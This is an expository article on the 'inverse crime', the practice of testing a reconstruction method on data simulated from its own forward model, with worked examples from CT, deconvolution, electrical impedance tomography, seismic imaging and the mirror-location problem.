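# The inverse crime: testing a reconstruction method on data simulated from its own model

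## What the inverse crime is and why it flatters a method

Researchers commit an inverse crime when they test a method for reconstructing hidden causes from data, and simulate the test data with the same model the method uses, or nearly the same one. Such a test overstates how well the method works on real data, which never follow the model exactly. The term comes from applied mathematics, and specialists in wave scattering and medical imaging have used it since the 1990s. The practice is more widespread than the term. Biologists simulate genetic sequences to test programs that infer evolutionary trees, and AI researchers create artificial activations (the internal signals of a neural network) to test tools that look for meaningful features in them.

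### X-ray tomography as an inverse problem

A CT scanner sends X-rays through a body from many directions and measures how much of each beam comes out on the other side. Doctors want to know the density of the tissue at each point inside, which the scanner does not measure. *Inverse Problems*, an overview from the Pacific Institute for the Mathematical Sciences, dates the mathematics of recovering the density from the measurements to Radon's work of 1917. Hounsfield and Cormack's work led to the first working machines much later and was honoured with the 1979 Nobel Prize for Medicine.

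A forward model predicts the data from the hidden quantity one wants to know. In the simplest forward model for CT, a beam weakens exponentially with the total density along its path, so taking the logarithm of each reading turns it into a plain sum. If we divide the body into pixels, list their densities as x, and record in a table A how far each ray travels through each pixel, the predicted readings are Ax. The inverse problem is to find x from the readings d.

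Inverse problems are often ill-posed, which means that a solution may not exist, may not be unique, or may change greatly when the data change slightly. In practice, small measurement errors can become large errors in the answer, as Arridge, Maass and colleagues (2019) explain in *Solving inverse problems using data-driven models*. In CT, the solution may also fail to be unique. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 unknown densities, but 180 viewing directions with 256 detectors each yield only 46,080 readings, so many different images fit the same scan perfectly. Reconstruction methods therefore rely on regularization, which makes the answer stable by adding assumptions about the unknown, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar densities. Kaipio and Somersalo (2005), in *Statistical and Computational Inverse Problems*, describe this as replacing the original equation with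 a nearby one whose solution is unique and remains stable under small errors.

Nobody knows the true density at every point inside a patient, so a reconstruction from a real scan can't be fully checked against the truth. Synthetic data make this check possible. A researcher draws an artificial body, computes the readings a scanner would record from it, adds noise, runs the reconstruction and compares the result with the drawing, which serves as the ground truth. The model that makes the data is the generator, and the model built into the method under test is the fitted model. Real scan data come from a physical process that differs from any fitted model. For example, Arridge and colleagues note that the simplest CT model assumes X-rays of a single energy and ignores scattering, whereas real X-ray tubes emit a range of energies and some of the photons scatter. The difference between the process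 that made the data and the fitted model is the model mismatch, which is zero if the researcher uses the fitted model as the generator.

### The definition and its origin

The standard warning appears in Colton and Kress's textbook *Inverse Acoustic and Electromagnetic Scattering Theory*, first published in 1992 and now in its fourth edition. The inverse problem in the book is to find the shape of an object from the sound or radio waves it scatters to a great distance. The forward problem has no explicit solutions available, so tests usually rely on simulated waves. Colton and Kress "put up a warning sign against inverse crimes" and require that the simulated data come from a forward solver with "no connection" to the inverse solver. They add that not all published reconstructions meet this requirement.

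Their reasoning is short. Suppose that m numbers, collected in a list a, describe the candidate shapes, and that a numerical method turns any such list into n predicted measurements g(a). To make test data, the researcher picks a true shape a₀ and computes g(a₀). If the reconstruction uses the same numerical method, its task is to solve

g(a) = g(a₀).

This is a finite system of equations with at least one exact solution, a₀, because the researcher used it to generate the data. Colton and Kress are not surprised that the method recovers the shape well, particularly when m and n are not too large. With measurements of a real object, there may be no list a for which g(a) equals the data.

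In *The inverse crime*, Wirgin (2018) credits the book with coining the expression, citing pages 121 and 289 of the 1992 edition and pages 133 and 304 of the 1998 edition. The wording he quotes is still in the fourth edition. Kaipio and Somersalo trace the concept, to the best of their knowledge, to a survey talk by Rainer Kress, who co-wrote the book.

The definitions differ somewhat in scope. Wirgin's covers using the same "or very nearly the same" theoretical ingredients to simulate the data and to invert it. Kaipio and Somersalo define the crime by its effect, which is that features of the numerical methods make the problem less ill-posed than it really is and so produce unrealistically optimistic results. They write that in practice it arises when the same model produces and inverts the data and when both steps use the same discretization, the division of a continuous object into a finite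 grid. They attribute this to a mistaken belief that the computational model is exact.

### The error that disappears

For a linear problem a line of algebra is enough to locate the flattery. Let x be the ground truth, T the generator and e the noise, so that the data are d = Tx + e. Let A be the fitted model, and let R be the reconstruction operator, the matrix that the method applies to the data to obtain its estimate Rd. Subtracting the truth from the estimate, and adding and subtracting RAx, gives

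Rd − x = (RA − I)x + R(T − A)x + Re,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every x unchanged. The term (RA − I)x is the regularization error, the distortion that the method would introduce even with perfect data and a perfect model. Re is the noise after reconstruction. R(T − A)x is the mismatch error, the disagreement between generator and fitted model after it has passed through the reconstruction. Setting T = A deletes the mismatch error for every x and every R.

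The same split works for nonlinear problems. In the lecture slides *Inverse Crimes, Model Discrepacy and Statistical Error Modeling*, Somersalo writes the data as the sum of a coarse model's prediction, that model's error, and noise. The modelling error depends on the unknown, so it behaves differently from ordinary noise. Averaging a hundred repeated scans shrinks the noise but not the modelling error, which is the same in every scan.

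The damage a mismatch does depends on R, and it can be large even with only two unknowns. In this example, the fitted model is A = [[1, 1], [1, 1.01]] and the ground truth is x = (1, 1). If A also generates the data, they are d = (2, 2.01), and inverting A returns (1, 1) exactly. If the true process instead has 1.02 in the lower right corner, the data are (2, 2.02), and inverting A returns (0, 2). The error is as long as x itself, so a change of about 1% in one matrix entry has caused a relative error of 100%.

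The formula accounts for the whole error. Exact inversion has no regularization error and the example has no noise, so only the mismatch (T − A)x contributes. The mismatch is only (0, 0.01), but the inverse of A has entries of magnitude about 100 and turns the mismatch into an error of (−1, 1). These entries are large because the two rows of A are nearly identical. The two measurements therefore carry almost the same information, and the method has to calculate the difference between the unknowns from a tiny difference between the measurements.

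Tikhonov regularization, a standard method, finds the x that minimizes |Ax − d|² + α|x|², where the number α sets the weight of the penalty on large solutions. For this A and α = 0.01, A² + 0.01·I equals 2.01·A, so the method divides the data by 2.01.

| Generator's lower right entry | Data | Exact inversion | Error | Tikhonov, α = 0.01 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (same as the fitted model) | (2, 2.01) | (1, 1) | 0% | (0.995, 1.000) | 0.35% |
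| 1.02 | (2, 2.02) | (0, 2) | 100% | (0.995, 1.005) | 0.50% |

Exact inversion ranks first in the same-model test. With the slightly different generator, exact inversion is useless, while the regularized method's results hardly change. The inverse crime can therefore inflate scores and also make the worse method rank first. It tends to favour methods that treat their model as exactly right.

Tikhonov regularization does well here partly because the ground truth suits it. The fitted model would also produce the data (2, 2.02) from a truth of (0, 2). In that case, exact inversion would have been right, and the regularized answer of (0.995, 1.005) would have been off by 70%. Since the data fit both a truth of (1, 1) under one matrix and a truth of (0, 2) under the other, choosing between them requires an assumption.

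A standard measure of this fragility is the condition number, the largest factor by which an inversion can magnify a relative error in the data. For the matrix A it is about 402. Kaipio and Somersalo invert a Laplace transform with 40 unknowns, a problem whose condition number is about 8.5 × 10²⁰. Rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic alone are enough to ruin a direct solution of that problem.

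Model mismatch can be harmless when inversion does not amplify errors. A university course page, *Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime*, includes a short program meant to demonstrate the effect. It prints a reconstruction error of 0.0191 without mismatch and 0.0189 with it, so the mismatched case is very slightly better, although the accompanying comment describes it as less favourable. The fitted model in the program is the identity matrix, so R is the identity too. The mismatch, a light blur of a smooth signal, therefore enters the result unamplified and is small compared with the noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.02. The page's general argument still holds, but only for ill-posed problems.

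The inverse crime also matters less when the data are noisier. *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026) compares a learned regularizer with total variation, a classical regularizer that penalizes changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, on scans with few viewing directions. Its main experiments generate the data with the reconstruction matrix itself, and a further experiment simulates the measurements on a grid five times finer. With same-model data, the learned method's lead ranged from 2.13 to 3.86 decibels of image quality across 5 to 90 viewing directions. Using data from one version of the finer grid changed that lead by at most 0.26 decibels. At noise levels of 0.05 and above, the mismatch was at most about 7% of the noise, and the conclusions were the same with either kind of data. At the low end of the noise range, the conclusions depended on which data were used.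 This is expected from the formula, because as Re shrinks, the mismatch error makes up more of the total, and leaving it out distorts the test more.

### What the generator and the fitted model can share

The plainest case is using identical code to simulate the data and to reconstruct from it, which few careful researchers now do. But the simulation and reconstruction can still share some elements without sharing all of them. The textbook chapter *Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes* calls it, half in jest, a serious crime to simulate and remove a blur with the same blurring function, and a felony to use the same grid as well.

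The usual remedy is to simulate the data on a finer grid. This changes the discretization, which is the easiest thing to change, but leaves the equations the same. *AdjointFlow* (2026) tests a learned reconstruction method on data from solvers of a different order, which use a different number of neighbouring grid points to approximate a derivative. For seismic imaging, the change had a negligible effect, which is good evidence that the method does not depend on the numerical errors of one solver. However, both solvers approximate the same wave equation, so the result does not show how well the method would work on ground that obeys a different one.

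Colton and Kress's own examples suggest how much separation "no connection" requires in practice. Olha Ivanyshyn supplied reconstructions of two shapes, a cushion and a pinched ball, from 128 simulated measurements with 2% noise. The data are computed from one integral equation for the scattering problem and the reconstruction from a different pair of integral equations, so the task no longer reduces to g(a) = g(a₀). The rule, read literally, would forbid even this, because both steps share the same physics and general numerical technique. A more workable reading is that the two solvers should not make the same errors.

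The simulation and the reconstruction can also share a noise model. Researchers often add Gaussian noise of constant strength to their simulated readings and then fit by least squares, which is the right fit for that noise. When few photons reach a detector, the counts instead follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance grows with the signal. On the course page, 5,000 samples of each kind drawn around a mean of 12 have a variance of 3.9 for Gaussian noise and 12.0 for Poisson noise. A method that gives every reading equal weight is poorly suited to Poisson noise, and a test with constant-strength Gaussian noise cannot reveal the problem.

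Assumptions about the unknown are harder to notice because they enter through the ground truth, not the forward model. *A variational framework for Bayesian inversion in moving boundary Darcy flow* (2026) estimates how easily fluid passes through a porous material from pressure readings. To avoid inverse crimes, it generates its data on a finer mesh than it uses for inversion, but it draws the true material from the prior, the probability distribution that the method assumes for the unknown. *VASTO* (2026) reconstructs blood vessels and the flow inside them from X-ray projections. Its data come from a mesh of 160 by 160 cells, and its reconstruction uses 80 by 80. But the true vessels pass through the same smoothing and sharpening steps as the reconstructed ones, so they always have the kind of shape the method can represent.

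In the error formula, this kind of sharing leaves the mismatch error in place but makes the regularization error (RA − I)x small, because the test uses only x for which the regularization works well. Tikhonov regularization benefited in the same way from the truth (1, 1) in the two-unknown example. *VASTO* also measures its mismatch and finds that the readings the coarse model predicts for the true vessels differ from the simulated data by 1.2%. Whether 1.2% is small depends on the reconstruction. In the two-unknown example, a 0.35% difference in the data ruined the answer under exact inversion but barely changed it under regularization.

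A method's settings can also carry information about the answer. Most regularized methods have at least one adjustable number, such as α, and a tester who has the ground truth can try several values and keep the one that gives the best picture, which no one can do for a patient. The reconstructions in Colton and Kress's book use regularization parameters chosen by trial and error, although the rule for stopping the iterations depends only on the fit to the data. *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* re-tunes every method for each kind of simulated data. This allows a fair comparison between methods adapted to their data, but it doesn't show how well a setting chosen on same-model data would work on data from the finer grid.

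### Checking code and predicting performance

Same-model data is still useful for finding bugs, because there is no mismatch to confuse with a coding error. The textbook chapter that mentions crimes and felonies also recommends testing reconstruction code extensively on simulated data before anything else. Each new part of the program can then be tested separately, whereas the source of a fault is hard to find with real measurements. In the two-unknown example, a program that inverts A must return (1, 1) from the data (2, 2.01), up to rounding, and any other answer points to a bug. If the generator is changed to use 1.02, a correct program returns (0, 2), and a programmer unaware of the change could spend a long time looking for a bug that doesn't exist. Drawing the truth from the prior provides a similar test for Bayesian methods, which report a range of plausible answers. If the code is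 right, those ranges should contain the truth at the stated rate, averaged over many draws.

Predicting how a method will perform on real data is a different task, and the test for it must include the mismatch error. *Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes* calls an excellent result on noise-free data with a shared grid "inconclusive at best", because the test doesn't measure robustness to modelling or measurement errors. Adding realistic noise tests robustness to measurement errors but not to modelling errors. Choosing between two methods is also a prediction about real data, even when the researcher reports only a ranking, and the table above shows a case where the ranking reverses.

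When a method is tested on data simulated from its own model, a failure is more informative than a success. Model mismatch can't explain the failure, so the cause must be the code, the regularization, the noise or the problem itself. Wirgin, who rejects the view that same-model tests are trivial, points out that they can expose problems with more than one solution. A success shows that the method works if its model is true. How much more a test can show depends on how the model that generates the data differs from the method's own. For example, simulating CT data on a finer grid tests the method against the errors of its coarse grid, but not against the effects of scattered photons, which both models still omit.

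## Deconvolution and electrical impedance tomography: the shared grid

Deconvolution is the task of undoing a blur, for example to sharpen an out-of-focus photograph. Siltanen's lecture notes *Computational Inverse Problems* (2010) work through a one-dimensional example, first with data simulated on the same grid used for the reconstruction, then with data simulated on a finer one. The example is simple enough to show exactly what changes between the two cases.

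### Undoing a blur

The signal is defined on the interval from 0 to 1. It equals 1 between 1/4 and 1/2, 2 between 3/4 and 7/8, and zero elsewhere. The blur replaces the value at each point with the average over a window of width 0.1 centred there. Siltanen represents both the signal and the blurred readings by their values at 64 equally spaced points, so the forward model A is a 64 by 64 matrix. The window reaches 3.15 grid spacings to either side, so on this grid each reading is the plain average of seven neighbouring values.

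In the first test, A generates the data and the reconstruction inverts A. In the second, the data come from a grid of 487 points, and Siltanen interpolates them to the 64 points before inverting the same A. Each test has one version without noise and one with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.02, which is 1% of the signal's highest value. The error is the norm of the difference between the reconstruction and the signal, as a percentage of the signal's norm.

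| Grid that generated the data | Error without noise | Error with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 64 points, the same as in the reconstruction | 0% | 40% |
| 487 points | 40% | 100% |

The 40% error in the noise-free case arises because the coarse model blurs the signal about 11% too widely. Its seven-point window covers a width of about 0.111, while the 49-point window on the 487-point grid covers about 0.101, which is close to the true width. When the coarse grid also generates the data, the data contain the same excess blur that the reconstruction removes, so the mistake has no effect.

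The inversion turns this small error into a large one. Moving the window by one point adds one signal value and drops another seven points behind it. Seven times the difference between two consecutive readings therefore equals the difference between two signal values seven points apart. To recover the signal, the inversion starts from the zeros beyond the ends and works inwards in steps of seven, so an error at one of the signal's jumps reappears at every seventh point after it.

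Repeating the calculation with an exact blur of width 0.1 gives an error of 43%, close to Siltanen's 40%. If the true blur were 0.111 wide, matching the coarse model, the error would be 13.5%, all of it at grid points next to the jumps. So most of the error comes from the coarse model's wrong blur width.

The perfect result on the shared grid also depended on the number of points. With 64 points, each reading is an average of seven values, and the matrix happens to have an inverse. When Siltanen repeats the same-grid test with 128 points, each reading is an average of thirteen values, and some different signals produce identical readings. The matrix therefore has no inverse, and the program returns no numbers, with or without noise.

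*Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes* treats a similar problem with a smooth blur and deliberately changes the blur. The blur reaches 0.041 to either side in the simulation and 0.040 in the reconstruction. The simulation also computes the readings at 1,000 points and interpolates them to the reconstruction's 64 points. Direct inversion then amplifies the small differences even when the data contain no noise. Because the blur and the grid change together, the chapter's plots cannot show how much error each change causes. Siltanen's example changes only the grid, but this alters the width of the blur by about 10%, compared with 2.5% in the chapter.

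### Treating the mismatch as noise

A coarse grid is often unavoidable, because a reconstruction may have to run the forward model many times. Kaipio and Somersalo (2007), in *Statistical inverse problems*, deal with the resulting error by including it in the statistical model of the data. If T is the accurate model and A the cheap one, the data are

d = Ax + (T − A)x + e.

The reconstruction still uses A but treats the middle term as a second source of noise. Nobody can calculate this term for a real patient, since it depends on the unknown x. However, a researcher can estimate its usual size and pattern before taking any measurements:

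1. Draw many plausible objects x from the prior.
2. Run both models on each object and record the difference between their predictions.
3. Calculate the mean of these differences and their covariance, which describes how much the error in each reading varies and how the errors in different readings vary together.
4. Subtract the mean from the real data, and add the covariance to that of the measurement noise when fitting.

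The two-unknown example from the previous section shows what this achieves. The true process has 1.02 where the fitted model has 1.01, and the truth (1, 1) gives the data (2, 2.02). Suppose the prior gives each unknown a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.001. The mismatch affects only the second reading, by 0.01 times the second unknown. It therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01, ten times that of the noise.

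A reconstruction that ignores the mismatch puts the second unknown at 1.96, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The true value of 1 is about seven standard deviations away, so the estimate is wrong and its standard deviation is far too small. Treating the mismatch as noise changes the estimate to 1.33 with a standard deviation of 0.58, which puts the true value within one standard deviation. The estimate improves because the method gives less weight to the second reading and more to the prior. This correction can't recover the information that a more accurate model would have extracted from that reading.

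Somersalo applies the same procedure to electrical impedance tomography (EIT), which produces an image of the body's electrical conductivity. Conductivity differs between tissues. Electrodes on the skin pass small currents through the body and measure the resulting voltages. EIT could be used for breast imaging, because benign and malignant lesions have different electrical properties at low frequencies. The forward model divides the body into a mesh of small elements and computes how the current spreads through them.

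In Somersalo's example, a fine mesh of 4,579 elements represents reality, and the reconstruction uses a coarse mesh of 1,024. Somersalo estimates the mismatch between the meshes from 2,500 conductivity patterns drawn from the prior. When the measurements are good, this mismatch is larger than the measurement noise. Assuming a larger independent noise would not capture two properties of the sampled errors. Their mean is not zero, so the coarse mesh shifts some voltages consistently in one direction, and they are correlated between measurements that use different current patterns.

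The lecture shows the corrected reconstructions as images and gives no error figures. Because 2,500 draws require 2,500 solutions on the fine mesh, it also describes a version that needs fewer. It starts with a few patterns from the prior, uses the data to update them, recalculates the mismatch for the updated patterns and repeats. Twenty rounds with 20 patterns would take 400 fine-mesh solutions. The updated patterns also resemble the patient more closely than random draws from the prior do, which matters because the mismatch depends on the object.

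The correction can only account for a difference between two models the researcher already has. Somersalo acknowledges this by describing the fine-mesh model as a "pretty good" replacement for reality. A test of the correction can therefore repeat the inverse crime. If the test data come from the same fine mesh, and the test objects from the same prior, the method has exactly the right statistics for the mismatch in the test. It would not have the right statistics for a patient whose chest is shaped differently from the one in both meshes.

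A researcher can extend the correction to such problems by including them in the accurate model. On the University of Eastern Finland page *Bayesian Approximation Error Approach*, Kaipio's research group reports that the method has worked with approximate physics, unknown boundary data and errors in the shape of the body. Nissinen's doctoral thesis, *Modelling Errors in Electrical Impedance Tomography*, applies it to coarse meshes, unknown body shape and unknown contact impedance (the resistance between electrode and skin), and evaluates it on both simulated and experimental data. The experimental data are the stronger test because their errors don't come from a distribution that the researcher chose.

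Other work focuses on the discretization error alone. *The Bayesian Finite Element Method in Inverse Problems* (Poot, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) compares three probabilistic models of this error and warns that the error can make estimates inaccurate and overconfident, as in the two-unknown example. For linear problems, *Discretization-free Bayesian inverse problems in distribution spaces* (Calvetti and Somersalo, 2026) aims to compute solutions without a discrete approximation of the forward model. This would remove the grid error but would not correct a wrong equation.

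### Making a simulated test harder

A researcher without real measurements can still make a simulated test much more demanding, first by using a much finer mesh for the simulation than for the reconstruction. The mesh should be much finer because the test only exposes the difference between the two meshes' errors. If the error falls with the square of the element size, a simulation mesh with elements half as wide has a quarter of the error, so the test exposes about three quarters of the reconstruction mesh's error. With elements a tenth as wide, it exposes 99%.

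The fine mesh also should not be a strict refinement, which is a mesh made by cutting each coarse element into smaller ones. In a strict refinement, every boundary in the coarse mesh is also a boundary in the fine one. If the test object's edges follow those boundaries, the reconstruction can represent the object perfectly, whereas the edge of a real tumour cuts across elements. In the blurred signal, all of the 13.5% error that remained after the width of the blur was matched came from jumps in awkward positions relative to the grid. The error would have been zero if the jumps had been exactly halfway between grid points. Siltanen chose 487 points so that the fine grid would not be a multiple of the coarse one. Somersalo's 4,579 elements are not a multiple of 1,024 either, so the fine mesh cannot come from cutting every coarse element into the same number of pieces.

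Simulated noise should match the instrument's noise. In EIT some voltages are much smaller than others, and adding noise equal to 1% of each reading would give the smallest voltages the smallest absolute errors. Real electronics have limited resolution. For example, a 12-bit converter with a range of 1 volt has steps of about 0.24 millivolts, so rounding alone can change a reading of 1 millivolt by 12%.

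Leaving the noise out can even make a method look worse than it is. UC San Diego's *Adding Noise to Synthetic Data* shows this with Occam's inversion, which finds the smoothest model that fits the data to within a set tolerance. The true model is a straight line with a slope of 1.0, and the method penalizes slope. With error bars of 0.75 on the data but no actual noise, the recovered slope is 0.74. With noise added, it is 0.89, because the noise uses up part of the tolerance and leaves less room to flatten the line. So an inverse crime can bias the result in either direction, depending on how the method uses its assumptions about noise.

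One draw of random noise is not enough either. Siltanen's errors of 40% and 100% with noise each come from a single reconstruction. Because this problem is linear, one can use the matrix to calculate the root-mean-square error over all possible draws, which is about 55% with data from the shared grid and about 69% with data from an exact blur. The finer grid still increases the error, but by much less than the jump from 40% to 100%, because the first draw was somewhat lucky and the second unlucky. In a nonlinear problem such as EIT there is usually no such formula, so the researcher has to repeat the reconstruction with many draws and report the spread.

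The method's settings should not depend on the known answer. Morozov's discrepancy principle, for example, sets the regularization strength so that the misfit equals the expected size of the noise. This requires an estimate of the noise but not the true image, so a hospital could apply it to a patient. A researcher can also fix the settings on one set of objects and report results on another, including the objects for which the settings work badly.

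A stricter test is a blind trial, in which one person creates the data and a second reconstructs the object without knowing what it is. The second person then cannot adjust the method or stop an iteration when the picture looks right. A blind trial is still an inverse crime if both people use the same forward solver, so the person who creates the data should also choose the solver that generates it, and preferably keep its details secret.

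A same-model test is still useful for exposing a faulty program. In *Toolkits and Techniques for Debugging Inverse Problems*, Boyle, Lionheart and Adler describe a sequence of checks for EIT software. They start with individual components, such as the forward model, which they compare with resistor networks and exact solutions. They then run simulated data through the assembled program, from simple cases to realistic ones, before turning to real measurements.

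The earlier checks are necessary because a same-model test can't detect an error in the forward model. If the simulation and the reconstruction contain the same mistake, its effects cancel. On Siltanen's coarse grid, the blur was 11% too wide, but the test still passed with an error of 0%. A programming mistake with the same effect would also have passed. The test on the 128-point grid failed without any programming mistake, because the problem on that grid had no unique solution.

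### Seismic imaging

Seismic surveys send sound waves into the ground and record the echoes. Researchers interpret the recordings in two main ways. Migration uses a map of wave speeds to turn the echoes into a picture of the underground boundaries. Full waveform inversion estimates the map itself by adjusting it until simulated recordings match the real ones. Both methods normally include a program that simulates waves, so a researcher who needs test data can generate it with the same model the method uses.

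This convenience is one reason inverse crimes persist, according to Trad and Sanchez in *Toward Realistic Modelling, Imaging and Inversion Testing*, a 2023 report for the seismic research group CREWES. Developers have to start testing every new program on simulated data so that they can find errors, and in universities the development never really ends. Real data are hard to obtain for publication, take a long time to prepare and often exceed what academic software can handle. A same-model test also lets researchers study one part of a complicated procedure at a time. But Trad and Sanchez think people become so used to simulated data that they forget how different real data are.

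Adding random noise to the simulated recordings doesn't solve the problem. Waves can bounce off the artificial edges of a simulation, and when the same program simulates and inverts the data, these false echoes become useful information. They illuminate the target as if instruments surrounded it, which makes imaging much easier than it is from the surface, even with the noise. Waveform inversion gains a second advantage because it corrects the map at each step using the difference between simulated and recorded waves. In a same-model test, all of that difference comes from errors in the map, so the correction points in the right direction. With real data, part of the difference comes from missing physics and pushes the map in the wrong direction.

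Trad and Sanchez measure the gap on Pluto, a standard artificial model of the ground with bodies of salt and six small reservoirs between and beneath them. They migrate three sets of recordings with nearly the correct map of wave speeds:

- Recordings that a third party simulated with an unknown program give an image that looks acceptable.
- Recordings from their own program, with the same positions for sources and receivers, show all the reservoirs with perfect clarity.
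- Recordings from a different wave solver, which include multiples (waves that bounce more than once), give an image with considerable noise under the salt, roughly halfway between the other two in quality.

They attribute the improvement in the second image mostly to the missing multiples and less to false echoes from the edges. Neither their migration program nor the generator that produced the clearest image models multiples. This shared physical simplification matters more here than shared numerical errors, and a finer grid would not have revealed it. The third test changes both the solver and the physics, so it can't completely separate their effects.

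The paper still uses the same-model image as an upper limit on the quality one can hope for from a given survey. If the real image falls far short of it, better removal of multiples might help. If even the same-model image misses a reservoir, the survey probably can't show it. This is sensible when the method treats both sets of data the same way, but the Occam example shows that the limit isn't guaranteed.

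Changing the grid helps with waveform inversion but can leave other shortcuts in place. For Foothills, a model of mountainous terrain, Trad and Sanchez generate the recordings on a finer grid than the inversion uses, but they first fill in the terrain to make a flat surface. The inversion then recovers detail near the surface that real data could not provide. When they place the sources and receivers on the actual slopes, the result is less sharp and, in their judgement, more realistic.

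The same report describes a laboratory experiment with real measurements. Two objects sit on a plate, and instruments on rotating arms send waves past them. With data simulated from a numerical copy of the setup, the inversion produces good results in one or two iterations. With the measured data, extracting the objects at all was difficult. Subtracting a second set of measurements, taken on the same plate without the objects, made it possible to detect both objects and to some degree see that they were hollow. The subtraction removed much of what the model failed to predict, but in field surveys it is rarely possible to record the ground without its reservoir.

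The fine and coarse descriptions of a river full of sand differ in kind, whereas the grids in these examples differ in spacing. In *Sediment Concentration Estimation via Multiscale Inverse Problem and Stochastic Homogenization*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) aim to estimate the amount of sediment in water from sound waves. Modelling every grain would take too much computation, so their reconstruction replaces the mixture with a smooth medium. At each point, the square of the medium's slowness (one divided by the speed of sound) is an average of the values for sand and water, weighted by the probability p of finding sand there. Recovering the medium therefore gives p, and adding up p gives the concentration.

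The simulated tank is 1 metre square, with sources along the bottom and receivers on the other three sides. The fitted model describes a smooth medium on a grid of 500 by 500 points. In the first experiment, which Li and colleagues label an inverse crime, the same model on the same grid generates the data. In the second, the data come from a grid of 5,000 by 5,000 cells, each containing either sand or water, so they include scattering from small-scale structure that the fitted model averages away. Li and colleagues run both experiments for a round cloud of sediment and for a profile based on measurements, in which the sediment collects near the bottom.

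With same-model data, the reconstructions are good for both distributions. Li and colleagues measure the misfit between simulated and recorded waves in two ways. The ordinary sum of squares gives a smooth image. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one signal has to move to become the other, gives a slightly smaller error but some unexpected ripples near the boundary.

Ripples appear in the reconstruction when the data come from the grainy mixture, because the method can fit the scattering only by adding structure to the smooth medium. Averaging the recordings from 50 random arrangements of the grains reduces the ripples. In a river, this would mean repeating the measurement after the grains had moved. Smoothing the medium during the inversion also reduces the ripples and requires only one set of recordings.

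Averaging works here because part of the mismatch is random, unlike the error of a coarse mesh, which is the same in every scan. Each arrangement of grains scatters the waves differently, and averaging 50 recordings reduces the variance of the random part by a factor of 50. Averaging does not remove the rest of the mismatch, which is the difference between the smooth model and the average behaviour of the mixture.

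Both parts affect the estimated concentrations. The table compares these estimates with the values that follow from p, which are 0.0294 for the round cloud and 0.0268 for the measured profile.

| Treatment of the grainy data | Round cloud | Error | Measured profile | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0252 | 14.3% | 0.0233 | 13.1% |
| Averaging 50 recordings | 0.0260 | 11.6% | 0.0230 | 14.4% |
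| Smoothing the medium | 0.0267 | 9.4% | 0.0240 | 10.5% |
| Both | 0.0263 | 10.7% | 0.0231 | 13.8% |

Averaging makes the images cleaner but slightly worsens the estimated concentration for the measured profile, so the ripples alone are not enough to judge the method. Li and colleagues report no concentrations for the same-model data, so the two experiments can be compared only by their images, and we do not know how much of the concentration error comes from the mismatch.

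The size of the errors also depends on which value is taken as the ground truth. The single simulated sample of the round cloud has a concentration of 0.0277, while the pattern it came from has 0.0294. Measured against the sample, the best estimate is off by only 3.6%. With 25 million cells, independent random placement of the sand would change the total by only about 0.1%, so chance can't explain the 6% gap between the two values. All eight estimates are below both values, which suggests a bias in the method or the model that more recordings of the same kind would not correct.

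## Locating a mirror: a defence of same-model tests

Colton and Kress want simulated data to come from a solver with "no connection" to the one under test. In *The inverse crime*, Wirgin asks what "no connection" means, what kind of answer a method gives under that rule, whether researchers should always avoid the inverse crime, and whether its results are always trivial. His examples are small enough to solve by hand.

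### Two answers from one measurement

Wirgin reduces the inverse problem to one unknown number φ, between 0 and 1, and one measurement d. In his first example the generator is a polynomial,

d = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂φ² + …,

with terms up to the power N. The fitted model has the same coefficients but stops at the power M. The reconstruction looks for every number ε at which the fitted model predicts exactly d. If M = N, the two models are identical and the test is an inverse crime. Wirgin takes "no connection" to mean that M and N differ, perhaps by a lot.

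If the generator is d = φ − φ² and the true value is 0.4, the measurement is 0.24. A reconstruction that uses the same model has to solve ε − ε² = 0.24, which has the solutions 0.4 and 0.6. Both values give the same measurement, so the data can't be used to choose between them, even though the model is perfect and there is no noise. For any quadratic with linear coefficient a₁ and quadratic coefficient a₂, the second solution is −φ − a₁/a₂.

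Wirgin concludes that the inverse crime isn't trivial, because the test produced an answer the researcher did not put in. He also finds it strange to call a method's accurate recovery of the unknown "trivial" when such recovery is the aim of solving an inverse problem.

The example is sound, but Wirgin overstates how common the ambiguity is. He writes that the solution is unique only if the polynomial is linear, but this counts solutions that are outside the permitted range or are not real numbers. With the model φ + 0.5φ² and a true value of 0.4, the second solution is −2.4, which the researcher can reject because φ lies between 0 and 1. The model φ + φ³ has only one real solution.

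He also disputes Colton and Kress's claim that a same-model equation always has the correct answer among its solutions, and offers a constant model as a counterexample. But a constant model gives the equation a₀ = a₀, which every ε satisfies, including the correct one, so the example is as ambiguous as possible without refuting the claim.

### The mirror

The second example is physical. A wave of a single frequency strikes a flat mirror head-on, and the unknown φ is the mirror's height. If the mirror conducts perfectly, the reading is

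d = −exp(−2ikφ),

where i is the square root of −1 and k is 2π divided by the wavelength. This is a complex number of size 1, and its angle records the point in its cycle at which the wave returns. Moving the mirror by half a wavelength changes the round trip by a whole wavelength, so the wave returns at the same point in its cycle and the reading stays the same. The solutions are therefore φ + nπ/k for every whole number n. The table lists those between 0 and 1 for a mirror at 0.4.

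| k | Wavelength | Heights that fit the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 4π | 0.5 | 0.15, 0.4, 0.65, 0.9 |
| 5π | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |
| 8π | 0.25 | 0.025, 0.15, 0.275, 0.4, 0.525, 0.65, 0.775, 0.9 |

Wirgin uses the ambiguity to improve the experiment. The false heights change with the frequency of the wave but the true height does not, so he proposes measuring at two or more frequencies and keeping the height that fits every reading. With k = 4π and k = 5π, only 0.4 fits both readings.

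The two frequencies have to be well chosen, a condition missing from Wirgin's statement of the remedy. All four heights that fit at k = 4π also fit at k = 8π, so the second reading doesn't rule out any of them. In general, any height that fits both readings differs from the true one by a multiple of π divided by the difference between the two values of k. If the two values of k differ by π or less, only one height between 0 and 1 can fit.

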